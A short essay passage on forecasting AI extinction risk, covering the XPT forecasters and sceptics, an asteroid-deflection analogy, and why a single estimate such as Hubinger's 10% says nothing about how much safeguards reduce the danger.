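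How people respond is largely a question about politics and institutions. One concerned participant in the collaboration cut an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention to AI had made a slowdown seem more likely. An AI researcher has no obvious advantage in predicting a slowdown, and a superforecaster with a good record on politics might do better. The XPT's sceptics also relied on facts about people. They argued that killing everyone would be very hard because some communities are remote and depend little on the rest of the world.

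Risk forecasters also have to specify which safeguards they assume and estimate how well those safeguards work. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. If astronomers were certain that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but only because people would act. Forecasters can therefore estimate the danger without deflection and then ask how much deflection would help. AI has no such natural starting point, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them. A government deciding whether to require a particular safeguard needs to know the chance of catastrophe with and without it, and a single figure such as Hubinger's 10% provides neither.
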